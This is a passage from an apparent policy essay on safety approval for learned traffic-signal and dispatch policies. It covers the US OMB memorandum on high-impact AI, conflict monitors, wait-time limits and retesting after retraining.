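Even a complete entry of this kind would have limited use for judging safety. A reader who learns that "staff can override the system" still doesn't know how long an override takes or what the signals do in the meantime. An entry would be much more useful if it gave the highest demand tested, the longest wait on each approach, the response to a failed detector, and the number of times the old controller had to take over. A developer could normally provide all of this without revealing its code.

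### Federal rules in the United States

The main American rule on testing is a White House budget office memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which requires federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact AI". The term includes AI whose output is the basis for decisions about health and safety or access to public programmes (ML Strategies, *OMB Issues New Guidance*, 2025).

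Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* lists seven safeguards, including testing and an impact assessment before deployment and monitoring afterwards. According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, the tests must simulate expected real-world outcomes. The word "expected" is a weakness for allocation policies, because an agency could meet the requirement by simulating ordinary demand without ever simulating a flood or a closed bridge.

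The memorandum sets firmer rules for what happens after a failure. An agency must have a plan to suspend high-impact AI that performs badly until the agency has fixed the problem, and must abandon the system if it can't adequately reduce the risk. Agencies had 365 days from April 2025 to document their compliance, and they must publicly disclose any waivers, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. A public list of waivers shows which systems run without the full safeguards.

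The memorandum's rules apply only to the federal government's own use of AI. If a federal hospital used a learned policy to choose which patients to phone, it would probably have to follow them, but a city ambulance service would not. The memorandum's definition of an agency excludes even the government of the District of Columbia. Tennessee runs the speed-limit policy on Interstate 24 itself, so the acceptance tests came from the state and its university partner, not from the memorandum.

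The federal approach has been fairly stable. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the Biden and Trump administrations' memoranda to the same decade of advocacy. Both require agencies to manage risks before they use AI. A city could copy the memoranda's safeguards into its own contracts without waiting for a law.

Local rules can also require disclosure without testing. New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires city agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they have used. If the Department of Buildings adopted a learned policy for sorting complaints, it would presumably have to list the policy, but the listing would not show whether poorer districts wait longer for an inspector.

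### What the signal cabinet prevents

The separate device in the signal cabinet, called a *conflict monitor* in North America, protects against conflicting greens better than any of these documents. A technician programs it with the pairs of signals that may be on together, such as northbound and southbound through traffic. The monitor measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps, so it checks the signals drivers see rather than the ones the software requested. If two signals that may not be on together are both on for about half a second, the monitor disconnects the controller from the lamps and sets the junction flashing until somebody resets it.

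The monitor is also easy to test completely. A monitor with 16 channels has 120 pairs, and a technician can check every one before the junction opens. No one can test a learned policy this thoroughly, because a junction with eight lanes and 0 to 20 cars waiting in each has about 38 billion combinations of queues.

However, the monitor checks only which lamps are on and, in some models, whether a yellow is too short. It has no information about traffic, so it does not detect when a policy blocks the junction by giving green to cars that have no room to leave it. It also does not detect a policy that never gives a side road a green, because a permanent red is a legal signal. It allows a walk signal alongside a green for turning cars wherever engineers have permitted that pair.

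In an ordinary controller, the timing settings limit how long a driver can wait. Suppose four phases run in a fixed order, each with at most 40 seconds of green and 5 seconds to change over. A driver who just misses a green waits at most 5 + 3 × 45 = 140 seconds for the next one. An engineer can work this out by hand without knowing the demand.

A maximum green time alone does not ensure the same limit on waiting if the policy can pick phases in any order. The policy could alternate between the two busiest phases all day, keep each green within 40 seconds, and never serve the other two. The city could restore the limit by fixing the phase order or setting a maximum wait.

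### Whether existing approval is enough

Engineers have good reasons to think a learned policy needs no special approval. The conflict monitor prevents the most dangerous error, and fixed limits on green and waiting times can prevent much of the neglect. Hand-written timing plans also go wrong when traffic changes and often stay wrong for years, and cities seldom test them against surges. If only learned policies had to pass such tests, a city might keep a worse fixed-time plan because it involved less paperwork. The preamble to the 2026 amendment similarly warns against extending the high-risk class further than the risk justifies.

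But a policy can pass the existing checks and still produce very bad results. The simulated Manchester policy that almost never let pedestrians cross would never have tripped a conflict monitor. Engineers can see from a timing plan that a crossing gets no green, but with a neural network they have to run it to find out, and the result applies only to the traffic they tested.

Much of what a city needs to test matters under any signal controller, whether or not it learns, including the longest wait on each approach, the time a slow walker has to cross and the effect of a failed detector. Applying the same limits to every controller would answer the complaint about unequal paperwork. Ambulance and inspection services have a stronger need for outcome tests because they have no equivalent of the conflict monitor. A rule can stop a dispatcher from sending one ambulance to two calls, but no hardware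 detects when a district has been left without cover.

Two tests seem specific to learned policies. One is to try the policy on demand well outside its training range, including a large rise in total demand. The other is to repeat the approval after retraining, which can change the policy's decisions even though no engineer has edited a rule. Frequent retraining makes it hard to repeat the approval thoroughly. With weekly retraining, four newer versions would be waiting by the end of a month of monitoring like Tennessee's. A city would have to accept fewer updates or rely on a quicker check, such as replaying the same set of difficult days overnight for every new version.
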